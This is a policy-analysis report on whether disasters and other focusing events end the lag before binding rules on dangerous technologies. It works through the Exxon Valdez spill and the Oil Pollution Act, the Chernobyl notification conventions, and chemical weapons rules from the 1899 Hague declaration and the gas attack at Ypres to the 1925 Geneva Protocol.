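# Do Crises End Governance Lags? Focusing Events and Binding Rules for Dangerous Technologies

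## What counts as a governance lag, a shock and a binding rule

A governance lag is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and the entry into force of a binding rule on it. Lags often last years, during which people can build and use the technology with no enforceable law to stop them. A common explanation is that lags end when a disaster or near-disaster prompts governments to act. Political scientists call this a focusing event, and this report also uses the shorter word shock. The answer to whether shocks end lags depends partly on the historical record and partly on how we define a lag, a shock and a rule.

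Legal scholars use a related term, the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a problem in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". His phrase compares two speeds, whereas a governance lag is the interval between two dates, so researchers can measure it and dispute the measurement.

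A long lag is also not necessarily a failure. Regulators know little about a young technology, as the American Academy of Actuaries points out in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1*, and a rule written too early may regulate too much or too little, or address an invention that soon fails. Some of the delay is deliberate for this reason. The case for waiting is weaker when regulators are likely to learn what they need to know from people being injured or killed.

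### The two ends of the lag

A governance lag starts when someone first shows that the capability works, whether in a laboratory, on a test range or in an attack. Secrecy can make that date uncertain, since people in a military programme may know that it works years before the public does.

The end of a lag is harder to date, because lawmaking has several stages that could count as the end. Governments sign a treaty to signal that they intend to join it. The treaty enters into force later, usually once enough of them have ratified it. Enforcement begins later still, when an inspector or a court acts on a breach. National laws pass through similar stages, as the US response to the September 11 attacks of 2001 shows. Thomas Birkland, the political scientist whose work supplies the standard definition of a focusing event, mentions in passing that the Department of Homeland Security officially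 came into being in late 2002 and opened in 2003 (Birkland (2019), *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*). The response took a little over a year if measured to the department's founding, and nearly sixteen months at the least if measured to its opening. It would be longer still if measured to the first penalty the department imposed.

Entry into force is the most workable of these end points. A signature alone commits a state to little, and enforcement is a poor marker because a rule that everybody obeys may never need to be enforced. However, using entry into force gives too much credit to rules that nobody applies.

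Where a shock precedes the rule, the lag has two parts:

governance lag = wait for the shock + response time

Response time is the time from a shock to the entry into force of the binding rule it prompts. The governance lag also includes the wait from the technology's first use to the shock, so it can be much longer. If a disaster happens thirty-nine years after first use and the rule enters into force a year later, the response time is one year and the lag is forty. If the first use is itself the disaster, the lag and the response time are the same.

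### Binding rules and soft ones

A binding rule is a treaty in force or a national law with legal consequences for breach. Guidelines, declarations, codes of conduct and voluntary pledges are soft law. People may follow them faithfully, but nobody can take a violator to court for the breach alone. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, Marchant concedes that soft law is far from perfect but argues that the alternatives are worse. His argument concerns what governments can achieve in practice while technology moves quickly. A pledge is still not a law, so it does not end a governance lag, however much good it does in the meantime.

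A governance lag can exist even when a technology is already subject to restraint or law. Marchant told ASU News that regulators have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise questions of privacy, autonomy and enhancement beyond those categories. The law can heavily regulate a medical technique as a product but leave the use that worries people unregulated. Each lag concerns a particular hazard, so one has to name the hazard before measuring the lag.

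A claim that a disaster "led to regulation" also has to specify the jurisdiction. Police and courts can enforce a national law against everyone in the territory, but the law stops at the border. A treaty can cover many countries, but it binds only the states that have joined, and those states often need to pass their own laws before it applies to a company or a laboratory. The same shock may therefore end the lag in the country where it happened without ending the international lag.

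### What makes an event a shock

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. He argued that statistics about a problem often fail to move officials without a push, which could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine.

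Birkland narrowed this considerably. His 1997 definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote in full, has four parts:

- The event is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it virtually simultaneously.

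By 2019 Birkland was proposing to drop Kingdon's other two meanings of "focusing event", the rise of a symbol and an official's private experience, because neither has an easily definable time and place. The narrower definition has a decisive advantage for measuring lags, since researchers can date an explosion but not the month in which a scanner became a metaphor.

Other theories of policymaking define "shock" more broadly. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, note that the Advocacy Coalition Framework, which explains policy through competing alliances of interested parties, also counts recessions and shifts in public opinion. Under so broad a definition, almost any law will have a shock in the years before it. In the narrower sense, a shock is a sudden, rare event that causes or reveals harm and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. This definition omits Birkland's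 condition about a definable area or community because some technological hazards could cause harm everywhere at once.

Birkland uses the term "potential focusing event" because nobody can tell on the day how much attention an event will attract. Researchers can only judge this from its effects, which he looked for over the next two years in his own studies. Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, points out that calling something a focusing event already implies that it attracted attention, so "focusing events attract attention" is true by definition. The claim that shocks end governance lags also becomes true by definition if historians only call an event a shock when it changed the law.

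Her study of the European Council, the summit of EU heads of state and government, shows that the Council's attention only loosely tracks the size of an event. The Council issued a declaration on the Iranian earthquake of June 1990 but none on the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, which had more than five times the toll of casualties and people affected. The leaders devoted their next meeting after Haiti to the Greek debt crisis. They condemned the Moscow theatre siege of October 2002, but the official account of their meetings does not mention the Beslan school siege of September 2004, which had a broadly similar number of dead and injured hostages. Across her whole dataset, events were more likely to reach the agenda if they were man-made, killed more people or happened in neighbouring countries, and less likely if there were competing events.

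Classifying an event by features visible within days, before anyone knows what lawmakers will do, avoids this circularity. The list of shocks then includes many that changed nothing, which is evidence people tend to leave out when they remember selectively.

### Near misses, demonstrations and long crises

A near miss is an event that could have caused a disaster but did not, because of luck or a defence that held. Near misses are awkward evidence because both sides of a debate can use them, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows. A reactor lost coolant and part of its fuel melted, but the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. Birkland found the nuclear industry more willing to talk to Congress about Three Mile Island than the oil industry was about the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska. Supporters of nuclear power could present the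 accident as a success for redundant safety systems, while opponents could use the same facts to argue that a disaster had been close. Birkland's definition of a shock includes events that merely reveal possible harm. A near miss can therefore qualify if the public hears of it at once, but not if officials keep it secret, even if it frightens them badly.

A demonstration is a planned event that shows a capability or a broken norm without causing mass harm. The case discussed later is the gene-edited births of 2018. Birkland's *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process* separates events that people create on purpose, such as protests, from "focal crisis events" such as sudden accidents or disasters. An unannounced experiment falls somewhere between the two, because the experimenter chooses when it happens but it can surprise everyone else as suddenly as an accident would.

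A "warning incident" is a harmful event or near miss that is smaller than a catastrophe but comes from the same hazard. Writers on AI call it a "warning shot". Like a secret near miss, a warning incident that stays out of the news is not a shock.

Long-running crises are the hardest to classify, and COVID-19 is the test case. DeLeo and colleagues checked the pandemic against Birkland's definition of a focusing event and concluded that it does not fit, although commentators and many scholars had called it one almost from the start. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was global, and it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is. Chinese officials reported the first cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, and American policymakers had weeks before the disease spread in their own communities. The public also learned of the outbreak later than officials did, but the evidence for this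 is thinner. DeLeo and colleagues put the head start of US health officials at a week or more, yet the *New York Times* was already reporting the outbreak on January 6. The lack of suddenness is the stronger objection, and it keeps COVID-19 outside the definition of a shock even without the condition about geography.

The pandemic nevertheless drew attention as a shock is expected to. The same authors modelled mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. They report that a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 percent more stories in the newspaper. For the 2003 SARS outbreak, the corresponding increases were 16 and 32 percent. These estimates should be treated with caution, because the COVID-19 data cover only nine months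 and the coefficients of a logarithmic model were read directly as percentages, which understates large effects, but the increases for COVID-19 are far larger than those for SARS whether or not the coefficients are converted.

Congress also passed eleven laws on the pandemic between March and the third quarter of 2020. They paid for tests, sick leave, business loans and relief. In the authors' assessment, none changed existing policy to prevent a similar crisis. The laws were therefore not binding rules on the hazard, even though all eleven were legally binding.

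DeLeo and colleagues propose sorting events by how fast the signs of trouble accumulate and how long the effects last. SARS emerged quickly and ended soon, the usual pattern of a shock. Signs of avian influenza accumulated slowly over several years. COVID-19 emerged quickly and its effects lasted, so it opened several policy windows, the short periods in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political climate coincide. Usage remains unsettled, and a newer article, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, calls the pandemic a prime example of a focusing event. Whether the pandemic treaty is evidence for or against the power of shocks therefore depends first on whether COVID-19 counts as one.

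### Three versions of the claim

"Only a crisis will get this regulated" can mean that shocks are necessary for binding rules, that they are sufficient, or that they speed up rules already under way. People switch between these meanings, though different evidence is relevant to each.

A foresight rule is a binding rule adopted before the harm it forbids has occurred on a scale that would count as a shock. DeLeo and colleagues describe a close case, in which the prospect of an avian influenza pandemic led American policymakers to revisit vaccine liability laws when the virus was infecting no more than 120 people a year. A few foresight rules would refute the claim that shocks are necessary for binding rules, but would be consistent with the weaker claim that such rules are rare.

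Two habits make shocks look more necessary for binding rules than they are. Researchers pick what Birkland calls "domains prone to disaster", and anyone who starts from famous disasters will seldom find a rule that came without one. Researchers also set no limit on response time, so any later law can be credited to any earlier disaster. Birkland's two-year limit would be too strict for most treaties, but without some limit and some evidence of a connection, such as negotiators citing the event, the claim that rules need shocks cannot be proved wrong. The claim matters because, if it is true, a tolerable shock has to come before hazard maturity, the point at which a technology can cause a catastrophe from which recovery is doubtful or impossible.

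Sufficiency, the idea that a shock will bring a rule, is easier to test and less well supported. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change the dominant issues on the agenda, but an issue on the agenda is still far from becoming law. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but, as DeLeo and colleagues observe, do not often lead to policy change. After the 1999 Columbine shooting, Congress did legislate harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few measures it had both the power and the votes to pass. Defenders of sufficiency have to say which rule they expected, because otherwise any statute will count as a success.

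Birkland himself holds the modest version. He writes in the 2019 paper that focusing events can help to break deadlocks or accelerate existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act soon after the September 11 attacks, but the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that America's civilian nuclear programme was practically dead by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that is often blamed for its decline.

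Breaking a deadlock is different from accelerating a trend, however. According to the publisher's summary of Birkland (1997), *After Disaster*, outrage over the *Exxon Valdez* ended a fourteen-year logjam in Congress over the regulation of oil spill cleanups, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed. The spill only sped up the law if the bill would have passed a few years later anyway, but if the logjam would have lasted indefinitely, the spill was necessary for that law, which is the strong version of the claim rather than the modest one. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from before the shock about whether a draft existed, whether votes were shifting, and whether the people blocking it had begun to give way.

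## How a shock is supposed to produce a rule

People have to complete at least six steps to turn a shock into a binding rule, and if any step fails, the governance lag continues.

1. Attention: the public and policymakers notice the event, and go on noticing it long enough to act.
2. A causal story: enough of them agree on what caused the harm and who should have prevented it.
3. A solution: somebody has a text, or at least a worked-out proposal, that fits the story.
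4. Consent: everyone with the power to block the proposal accepts it or gives way.
5. Adoption: a legislature passes the law, or a conference of states adopts the treaty.
6. Entry into force: the law takes effect, or enough states ratify the treaty.

The order is loose, since officials often draft the solution years before the event. But every step has to happen, so the chance that a shock leads to a rule is a product of conditional chances:

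P(rule) = P(attention) × P(story, given attention) × P(solution, given both) × … × P(entry into force, given all earlier steps)

Suppose each of the six steps has a 90 percent chance of success once the others have succeeded. The chance of a rule is then 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. If the chance of consent is only 10 percent, the chance of a rule falls to about 6 percent, and making attention certain barely raises it. Raising the chance of consent to 50 percent would raise the chance of a rule to about 30 percent. These numbers are invented, and a real disaster can improve several of the chances at once, because frightened voters also put pressure on opponents. The formula also covers only rules that arrive by this route. Some rules would have passed without the shock, so its contribution is the chance of a rule with it minus the chance without it.

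Even attention, the step that shocks affect most directly, is erratic. Police in the United States kill many unarmed Black men every year, but almost none of those deaths receive anything like the coverage that followed George Floyd's in 2020. In UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, the political scientist Amber Boydstun says that Floyd's case had a shocking video but was no different in its underlying nature. Harm draws more attention when it is concentrated. Birkland, following Kingdon, notes that one plane crash is more dramatic than scattered road accidents, although flying is statistically safer. Events that happen close together also reinforce each other. When Kingdon interviewed American transport experts, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision in San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago.

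People can pay attention to the same event and still disagree about which problems it exposed. The September 11 hijackers carried weapons through checkpoints and broke into cockpits that did not lock. Birkland found that the debate afterward went well beyond screening and doors, with proposals ranging from better bomb detectors to security controls on airport employees. Congress also passed the Patriot Act before the commission that investigated the attacks existed.

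An issue that reaches the agenda may still not become law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate phase, which succeeds only when a government selects an idea over its competitors and formally makes it policy. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland lists conditions for turning awareness into policy: media attention, salience to a large part of the public, advocacy groups, and existing policy ideas. A disaster can produce the first two within days, but advocacy groups and policy ideas usually take years to develop.

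### What the theories of policymaking add

Kingdon's account, now called the multiple streams approach, explains why existing drafts matter. He described policymaking as three largely independent streams: problems, solutions worked out by specialists, and politics. When the three come together and a policy window opens, a "policy entrepreneur", someone promoting a favoured solution, has to attach it to the problem before the window closes. Kingdon thought a change in an indicator such as unemployment or crime could open a window even without a disaster.

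Baumgartner and Jones wanted to explain why policies hardly change for long periods and then change abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. In quiet periods, a "policy monopoly" of insiders runs a field with little outside scrutiny. When outsiders start paying attention, they are usually critical, and the monopoly weakens. A shock can therefore change who has a veto as well as what veto holders think. A single joint committee of Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a mandate to promote reactors, dominated American nuclear power policy until the 1970s. Several committees and a new regulator then replaced them, a change that began well before the Three Mile Island accident.

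The Advocacy Coalition Framework gives outside events a larger role. Its founders, Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, argued that shared beliefs hold each rival coalition together and that evidence mostly changes its views on details. Major policy change therefore needs an external shock, such as a disaster, a recession or a change of government, which shifts votes, money or public support from one coalition to another. They did not consider the shock enough by itself, because a coalition still has to exploit it. Later versions added other routes to major change, including negotiated settlements between coalitions that have tired of a stalemate.

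Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, was more pessimistic about what attention achieves, arguing that most domestic problems suddenly become prominent, stay so briefly and then fade while still largely unresolved. His cycle has five stages: a pre-problem stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, realisation of the cost of progress, gradual loss of interest, and a post-problem stage. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared this cycle with the activity of government organisations and found that their activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern.

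These theorists disagree about whether change needs a shock. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith originally said that major change does need one, although they used the word "shock" broadly. Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones all described change without a disaster. The theorists also disagree about what remains after attention fades. Baumgartner and Jones argued that a burst of attention can replace the institutions that run a field, so its effects last, whereas Downs emphasised how much of the problem survives.

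Birkland originally assumed that a disaster clarifies its causes and so narrows the range of solutions. By 2019 he considered this "at best incomplete". He now expects an event to multiply explanations and proposals at first, and the range to narrow over time. Clarity could even make change harder, because legislators need some ambiguity to compromise, and defenders of the status quo may resist more firmly without it. This reasoning supports his modest claim about events breaking deadlocks and speeding up trends.

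Matejova (2023), in *Silver Linings*, attributes more influence to disasters. She distinguishes a trigger, which a similar event could replace, from a critical juncture, which puts institutions on an unplanned path. One of her examples is the oil well that blew out off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969, days after Richard Nixon became president. Nixon had not campaigned on the environment, yet he later signed the National Environmental Policy Act. Matejova accepts that the spill could also be seen as accelerating existing conditions. The *Exxon Valdez* spill, another of her cases, is a better test because there is a long record of what Congress had tried beforehand.

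### The *Exxon Valdez* and a bill that already existed

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound on March 24, 1989, and spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil. President George H.W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on August 18, 1990, just under seventeen months later. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990: Legislation in the wake of a crisis* presents this as a familiar American pattern, in which a crisis prompts Congress to act.

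Yet NOAA's *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from the US ocean and atmosphere agency, shows that Congressman Walter Jones introduced the bill on March 16, eight days before the tanker hit the reef. Jones (1989), in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, recounts that his committee held its first hearings on a comprehensive bill fourteen years earlier, and that the House had since passed some version in five Congresses. In 1986 Congress even enacted a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for a cleanup fund, on condition that a later law set up the rest of the scheme.

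Congress had already made spillers liable for cleanup costs, up to a limit, after the *Torrey Canyon* tanker disaster off England in 1967 and the Santa Barbara blowout. But it did not pass the comprehensive bill after larger spills. The *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, and from June 1979 the Ixtoc I well in Mexico's Bay of Campeche leaked at least 125 million. The discovery of toxic waste under the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State set the bill back by drawing Congress's attention to hazardous chemicals. In 1980 negotiators dropped the oil provisions from what became the law on waste cleanup, which took over the nickname "Superfund" from supporters of the oil bill.

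The main obstacle was that the House wanted a single federal system to pre-empt, or override, state cleanup funds and liability laws, and the Senate did not. The two sides had moved closer before 1989. The Reagan administration dropped its opposition to a federal scheme in 1984, and two years later the House offered to let states keep their funds. The Senate then passed a bill that pre-empted nothing. However, Jones described the two bills as still "miles apart", and in June 1989, three months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, his committee voted 26 to 16 to override state liability laws again.

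The spill held attention, which Birkland credits to its setting in a supposedly pristine wilderness and to the technology that let broadcasters send pictures across the country in real time. People variously blamed the captain, lax regulation and the country's appetite for oil, but they agreed more readily that the law was weak. Exxon had already spent over $200 million on the cleanup when Jones wrote, while the main federal cleanup fund held $7.3 million. Donaldson (1992), in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, counts four overlapping federal statutes, in addition to an 1851 law that let shipowners limit their liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus its pending freight.

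More spills followed while Congress deliberated. Three vessels spilled oil in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas within 24 hours that June. NOAA (2015) estimates that accidents released a further 8 million gallons along the US coastline between the summers of 1989 and 1990, so the Act should not be attributed to one tanker spill alone.

Mulkern (2010) reports in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* that pre-emption was one of the last questions Congress resolved. Its supporters gave way, and the final Act left state laws in place. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute told Mulkern that Bush obtained a cap on liability after threatening a veto, and that Bush wanted environmental credentials for his re-election campaign. Nobody in either chamber voted against the final text.

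This record fits the claim that the spill broke a deadlock better than the claim that it sped up a law already on its way. A draft existed and the gap had narrowed, but the disagreement that had blocked the bill remained after the tanker ran aground. Congress might have acted anyway, because the dormant oil tax would lapse at the end of 1990 without a new law. But when an earlier deadline passed in September 1987, Congress extended it. The case also gives some support to Matejova's view that the features of a particular disaster matter, since much larger spills abroad had not been enough. But the politics of 1989 were also different, so we cannot tell from this case how much the Alaskan setting contributed.

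The Act then took effect in stages. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* calculated that the first ship would probably not sail under an approved contingency plan until about August 1993, more than four years after the spill. Measuring the response time only up to the president's signature leaves out the delay that followed it.

### Chernobyl and the nuclear conventions

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986 led to international law much faster. Exactly five months later, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). One requires states to give prompt warning of an accident, and the other sets out how they request and manage emergency help.

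Here too, the drafters could build on earlier work. Szasz (1986), in *International Atomic Energy Agency*, notes that the IAEA had developed guidelines on both subjects in 1983 and 1984. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the guidelines on reporting accidents, so its government could hardly object in principle to the warning convention, which was based on them.

Other governments also had a specific complaint about the accident. Soviet officials had taken nearly three days to disclose it, while fallout spread across Europe. A duty to warn neighbouring countries addressed that complaint without requiring any country to close its reactors, which most governments wanted to keep. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power".

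Getting states to agree meant limiting what the convention required. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers promised to disclose serious ones voluntarily. States must report a civilian release only if it is likely to cross a border and matters for another country's radiological safety. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference passed such proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

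The new duty probably would not have made much difference in April 1986. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to grasp the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would cross Soviet borders. If he was telling the truth, Soviet officials might have concluded that the convention did not require them to report anything.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) entered into force quickly because it required the consent of only three states. It took effect on October 27, thirty days after the third state consented and six months after the Chernobyl accident. Three parties is a very small start for a treaty, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the convention now lists 136, including four international organisations. The convention on assistance entered into force in February 1987.

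Three Mile Island, seven years before Chernobyl, produced no treaty. The accident sent no harmful fallout into other countries, and American regulators could themselves deal with the failings it revealed, such as poor operator training. According to the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster*, the accident's intangible effects also had less concrete results in an American debate that was already highly polarised. The accident did prompt the IAEA to write non-binding guidelines on exchanging information about accidents, which gave negotiators a text to work from after Chernobyl. A shock that produces no binding rule can therefore shorten the response to a later shock.

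Rules on preventing accidents took far longer than rules on reporting them. Blix said in September 1986 that the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum safety standards, but governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994. It entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl. Its preamble calls it an "incentive Convention", which commits states to fundamental safety principles rather than detailed standards. A plausible reason for the delay is that governments were reluctant to agree to binding standards, which would have constrained how they built and ran their own reactors. The lack of a draft is a less likely explanation, because the IAEA already had voluntary safety codes in 1986. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 also changed which governments had to agree. The response time to Chernobyl was therefore six months if one measures the rules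 on reporting, and more than ten years if one measures the rules on prevention.

### Why windows close

After a disaster, opponents of a new rule often need only to delay it. Birkland writes that supporters of change must push as many ideas as possible while people are alarmed, whereas defenders of the status quo can wait until the pressure eases and the costs become apparent. After school shootings, for example, the National Rifle Association and its allies argue that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain and warn against hasty decisions. Many proposals fail even without an organised campaign against them, because they are unconstitutional or have too few votes.

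Some windows close faster than others. Congress could take almost seventeen months over the Oil Pollution Act partly because 1989 was not an election year, a former Republican counsel who worked on the bill told Mulkern. The oil industry also supported the final law, so few people had a reason to stall until the window closed.

Disasters can also use up the money needed to respond to them. In *Defocusing Disasters?*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) model climate disasters that make cutting emissions look more worthwhile but also destroy output and force governments to pay for reconstruction. Greater attention may therefore not lead to policy. This is a theoretical result about climate policy, and it probably matters less for a ban on a weapon or an experiment, because such a ban costs the government little.

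A newer concern is that the public is growing numb to such events. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches for eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and found significantly less interest in those during and after it. It attributes the decline to misinformation, polarisation and the volume of information. But eighteen storms is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in size and in where they land. Searches also measure only the attention step, so the finding does not show that legislators have become less likely to act.

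Birkland suspects that events may stop working as focusing events if they become frequent. That seems to conflict with Kingdon's observation that two crashes close together attract more attention than one, and with the run of oil spills in 1989 and 1990. Both could be true if repetition helps when people see it as a sign of a new trend and a bill is already moving through the legislature, but has less effect once people regard the harm as normal.

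## From chlorine at Ypres to the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1915 to 1997

Chemical weapons are a less clear case of a shock producing a rule than they seem. Governments had already restricted gas weapons almost sixteen years before Germany released chlorine gas near the Belgian town of Ypres in April 1915. They signed the Geneva Protocol against gas warfare ten years after the attack, but did not agree to give up chemical weapons until the 1990s.

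### The rule before the attack

The first restriction on gas came from a peace conference at The Hague in 1899. States that joined the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It entered into force on September 4, 1900, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. This was a foresight rule, because no army had yet used industrially made gas on a large scale.

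The declaration built on an older custom against poison. The Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* traces the first written version to a Franco-German treaty of 1675, and notes that over a dozen European states signed a similar declaration at Brussels in 1874 but never ratified it. A separate Hague convention of 1899, which governments renewed in 1907, also banned "poison or poisoned arms". Most lawyers who commented on that clause before 1915 had poisoned wells and food in mind, not gas.

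The 1899 declaration had several gaps. It covered only projectiles, so a government could argue that releasing gas from a fixed container was lawful. It covered only those whose "sole object" was to spread gas, so a government could also defend a gas shell that burst into damaging fragments. The declaration applied only in wars between its parties, and it lapsed if a state outside it joined the fighting. The United States did not join. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that future weapons might prove decisive without causing superfluous suffering, according to *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench.

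### The attack and the answer in kind

German soldiers carried 5,730 cylinders of liquid chlorine into the front line near Ypres. At about five in the afternoon on April 22, 1915, they released the gas along six and a half kilometres of front, and the wind carried it into trenches held by two French divisions. Many of the troops fled, leaving a gap of about six kilometres. The German infantry advanced behind the cloud, then dug in, although they might have taken Ypres almost unopposed. General Erich von Falkenhayn, the head of the German army, had wanted the gas mainly to cover the transfer of units to the Eastern Front.

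The number of casualties is uncertain. The Allies reported 5,000 killed and 15,000 wounded. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues) gives at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured. A later estimate for the French troops is 800 to 1,400 dead among 2,000 to 3,000 casualties. The Germans said they had treated 200 gas casualties, of whom 12 died, but they could count only the people who reached German doctors. Allied propaganda probably inflated the highest figures.

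Both sides had used chemicals in the war before Ypres. French troops used ethyl bromoacetate, a tear gas, in August 1914 (Renn 2017), and the German army used another irritant against Russian troops at Bolimov on January 31, 1915 (*Chemical Weapons Use Doctrine in the 20th Century*). These gases were meant to irritate rather than kill, so Ypres is the better starting date for the lag in governing lethal gas. Because Ypres was also the shock, the lag and the response time are the same.

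German officials defended the attack by arguing that the declaration covered only projectiles, not gas released from cylinders, according to *Germany's Use of Chemical Warfare in World War I*. They also accused France of breaking the rules first. An official press report of June 25, 1915, reproduced in *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas*, quoted a French War Ministry memo from that February about gas weapons. Those weapons existed but were not lethal. After the war, German lawyers added that gas was not a "poison" in the sense of the Hague conventions. These arguments show that German officials thought the rule needed an answer, but they are weak evidence that the rule influenced the decision to attack, because most of them date from afterwards.

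French leaders considered that the German attack had released France from its promise, and decided within 48 hours to retaliate in kind. France could not do so quickly because it had imported its liquid chlorine from Germany before the war, and now had to buy it from Britain and build its own plants. British troops released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and the French launched their first cloud attack in February 1916.

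The 1899 declaration still delayed one French weapon by about eight months, while both sides were already releasing chlorine or preparing to. The government ordered shells filled with hydrocyanic acid in June 1915 but postponed their use because firing a lethal gas shell would have been an obvious violation. French gunners first fired them at Verdun in February 1916.

Governments made few formal protests about the attack at Ypres. In February 1918 the Red Cross made the first prominent appeal to renounce gas, and both sides questioned its motives. By then masks and training protected soldiers from the worst effects, and many regarded gas as one more misery of the trenches. *Chemical Weapons Use Doctrine in the 20th Century* puts the toll from gas by the end of the war at 100,000 dead and over a million injured. The shock of the attack led first to an arms race, and the effort to write a new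 rule began only after the fighting stopped.

### From Versailles to Geneva

The first new binding rule applied to the losing side. Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles prohibited Germany from making or importing poison gas, and the Allies put similar clauses in their treaties with Germany's partners. Versailles entered into force in January 1920, less than five years after Ypres. Its gas ban was stricter than the Geneva Protocol because it covered production as well as use, but the victors did not accept the same limits. The German army and chemical industry evaded the ban by bringing in gas from Soviet Russia. This became known abroad after phosgene leaked from a storage tank in Hamburg in 1928.

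The war did not settle whether gas deserved a special ban. Defenders of gas called it humane and cited British figures, in which 6,062 of the 180,983 soldiers listed as gassed had died, or about 3.3 percent. Bullets and shrapnel killed a much larger share of the people they hit. The Trench points out that these statistics left out whole categories of victims, and nobody had yet counted the long-term effects. Opponents described what individual victims had suffered and warned that aircraft would drop gas on cities in the next war. Part of the case for a ban therefore rested on a prediction of attacks worse than Ypres.

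In November 1921 the United States convened a conference in Washington, mainly to limit navies. A subcommittee on gas reported on January 6, 1922 that governments could not supervise research, and could not restrict manufacture because industry needed several of the gases in peacetime. It thought the only practical limit was a ban on gassing cities and other large groups of non-combatants, which would have let armies lawfully continue gassing each other.

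The American delegation did not want this outcome, although its own experts on the subcommittee favoured unrestricted use. It cited American public opinion and had the support of the US Navy's General Board, which thought gas might become efficient enough to endanger civilisation. On the day the subcommittee reported, Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, proposed a ban on all use of gas in war, with wording taken from the Treaty of Versailles. The conference adopted the ban as Article V of a treaty that also restricted submarine warfare. France objected to the submarine clauses and refused to ratify, so the treaty never entered into force.

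Five Central American states copied the substance of Article V into an arms limitation convention, which took effect in November 1924. It was the first treaty of the period to ban gas among states that had not just lost a war. None of its members had a significant chemical arsenal, so it is easy to overlook.

The Geneva Protocol came from a conference that opened in Geneva on May 4, 1925 to regulate the international arms trade. The initial proposals covered only conventional weapons. Senator Theodore Burton of the United States then raised the question of gas, according to The Trench's *Geneva Protocol at 90*, and the Americans proposed to ban trade in chemical weapons. This required delegates to distinguish chlorine shipped for industry from chlorine shipped for war, a difficulty now known as the dual-use problem. They had neither the time nor the expertise to solve it. Instead, they took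 up the language of Article V, extended it to bacteriological warfare, and on June 17 signed a ban on use rather than trade. The Protocol entered into force in February 1928.

### Why the Protocol became a promise not to strike first

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical weapons in war. It does not ban developing, making, storing or selling them, and it does not provide for inspections or penalties. These omissions are partly due to the dual-use problem, since many of the chemicals also have civilian uses, but governments also wanted to keep the weapons in case an enemy used them first.

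Many states, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, wrote this condition into the reservations they attached when they joined. Under a typical reservation, the state would observe the ban only towards other parties, and the ban would cease to apply towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. These reservations turned the Protocol into a promise not to use gas first.

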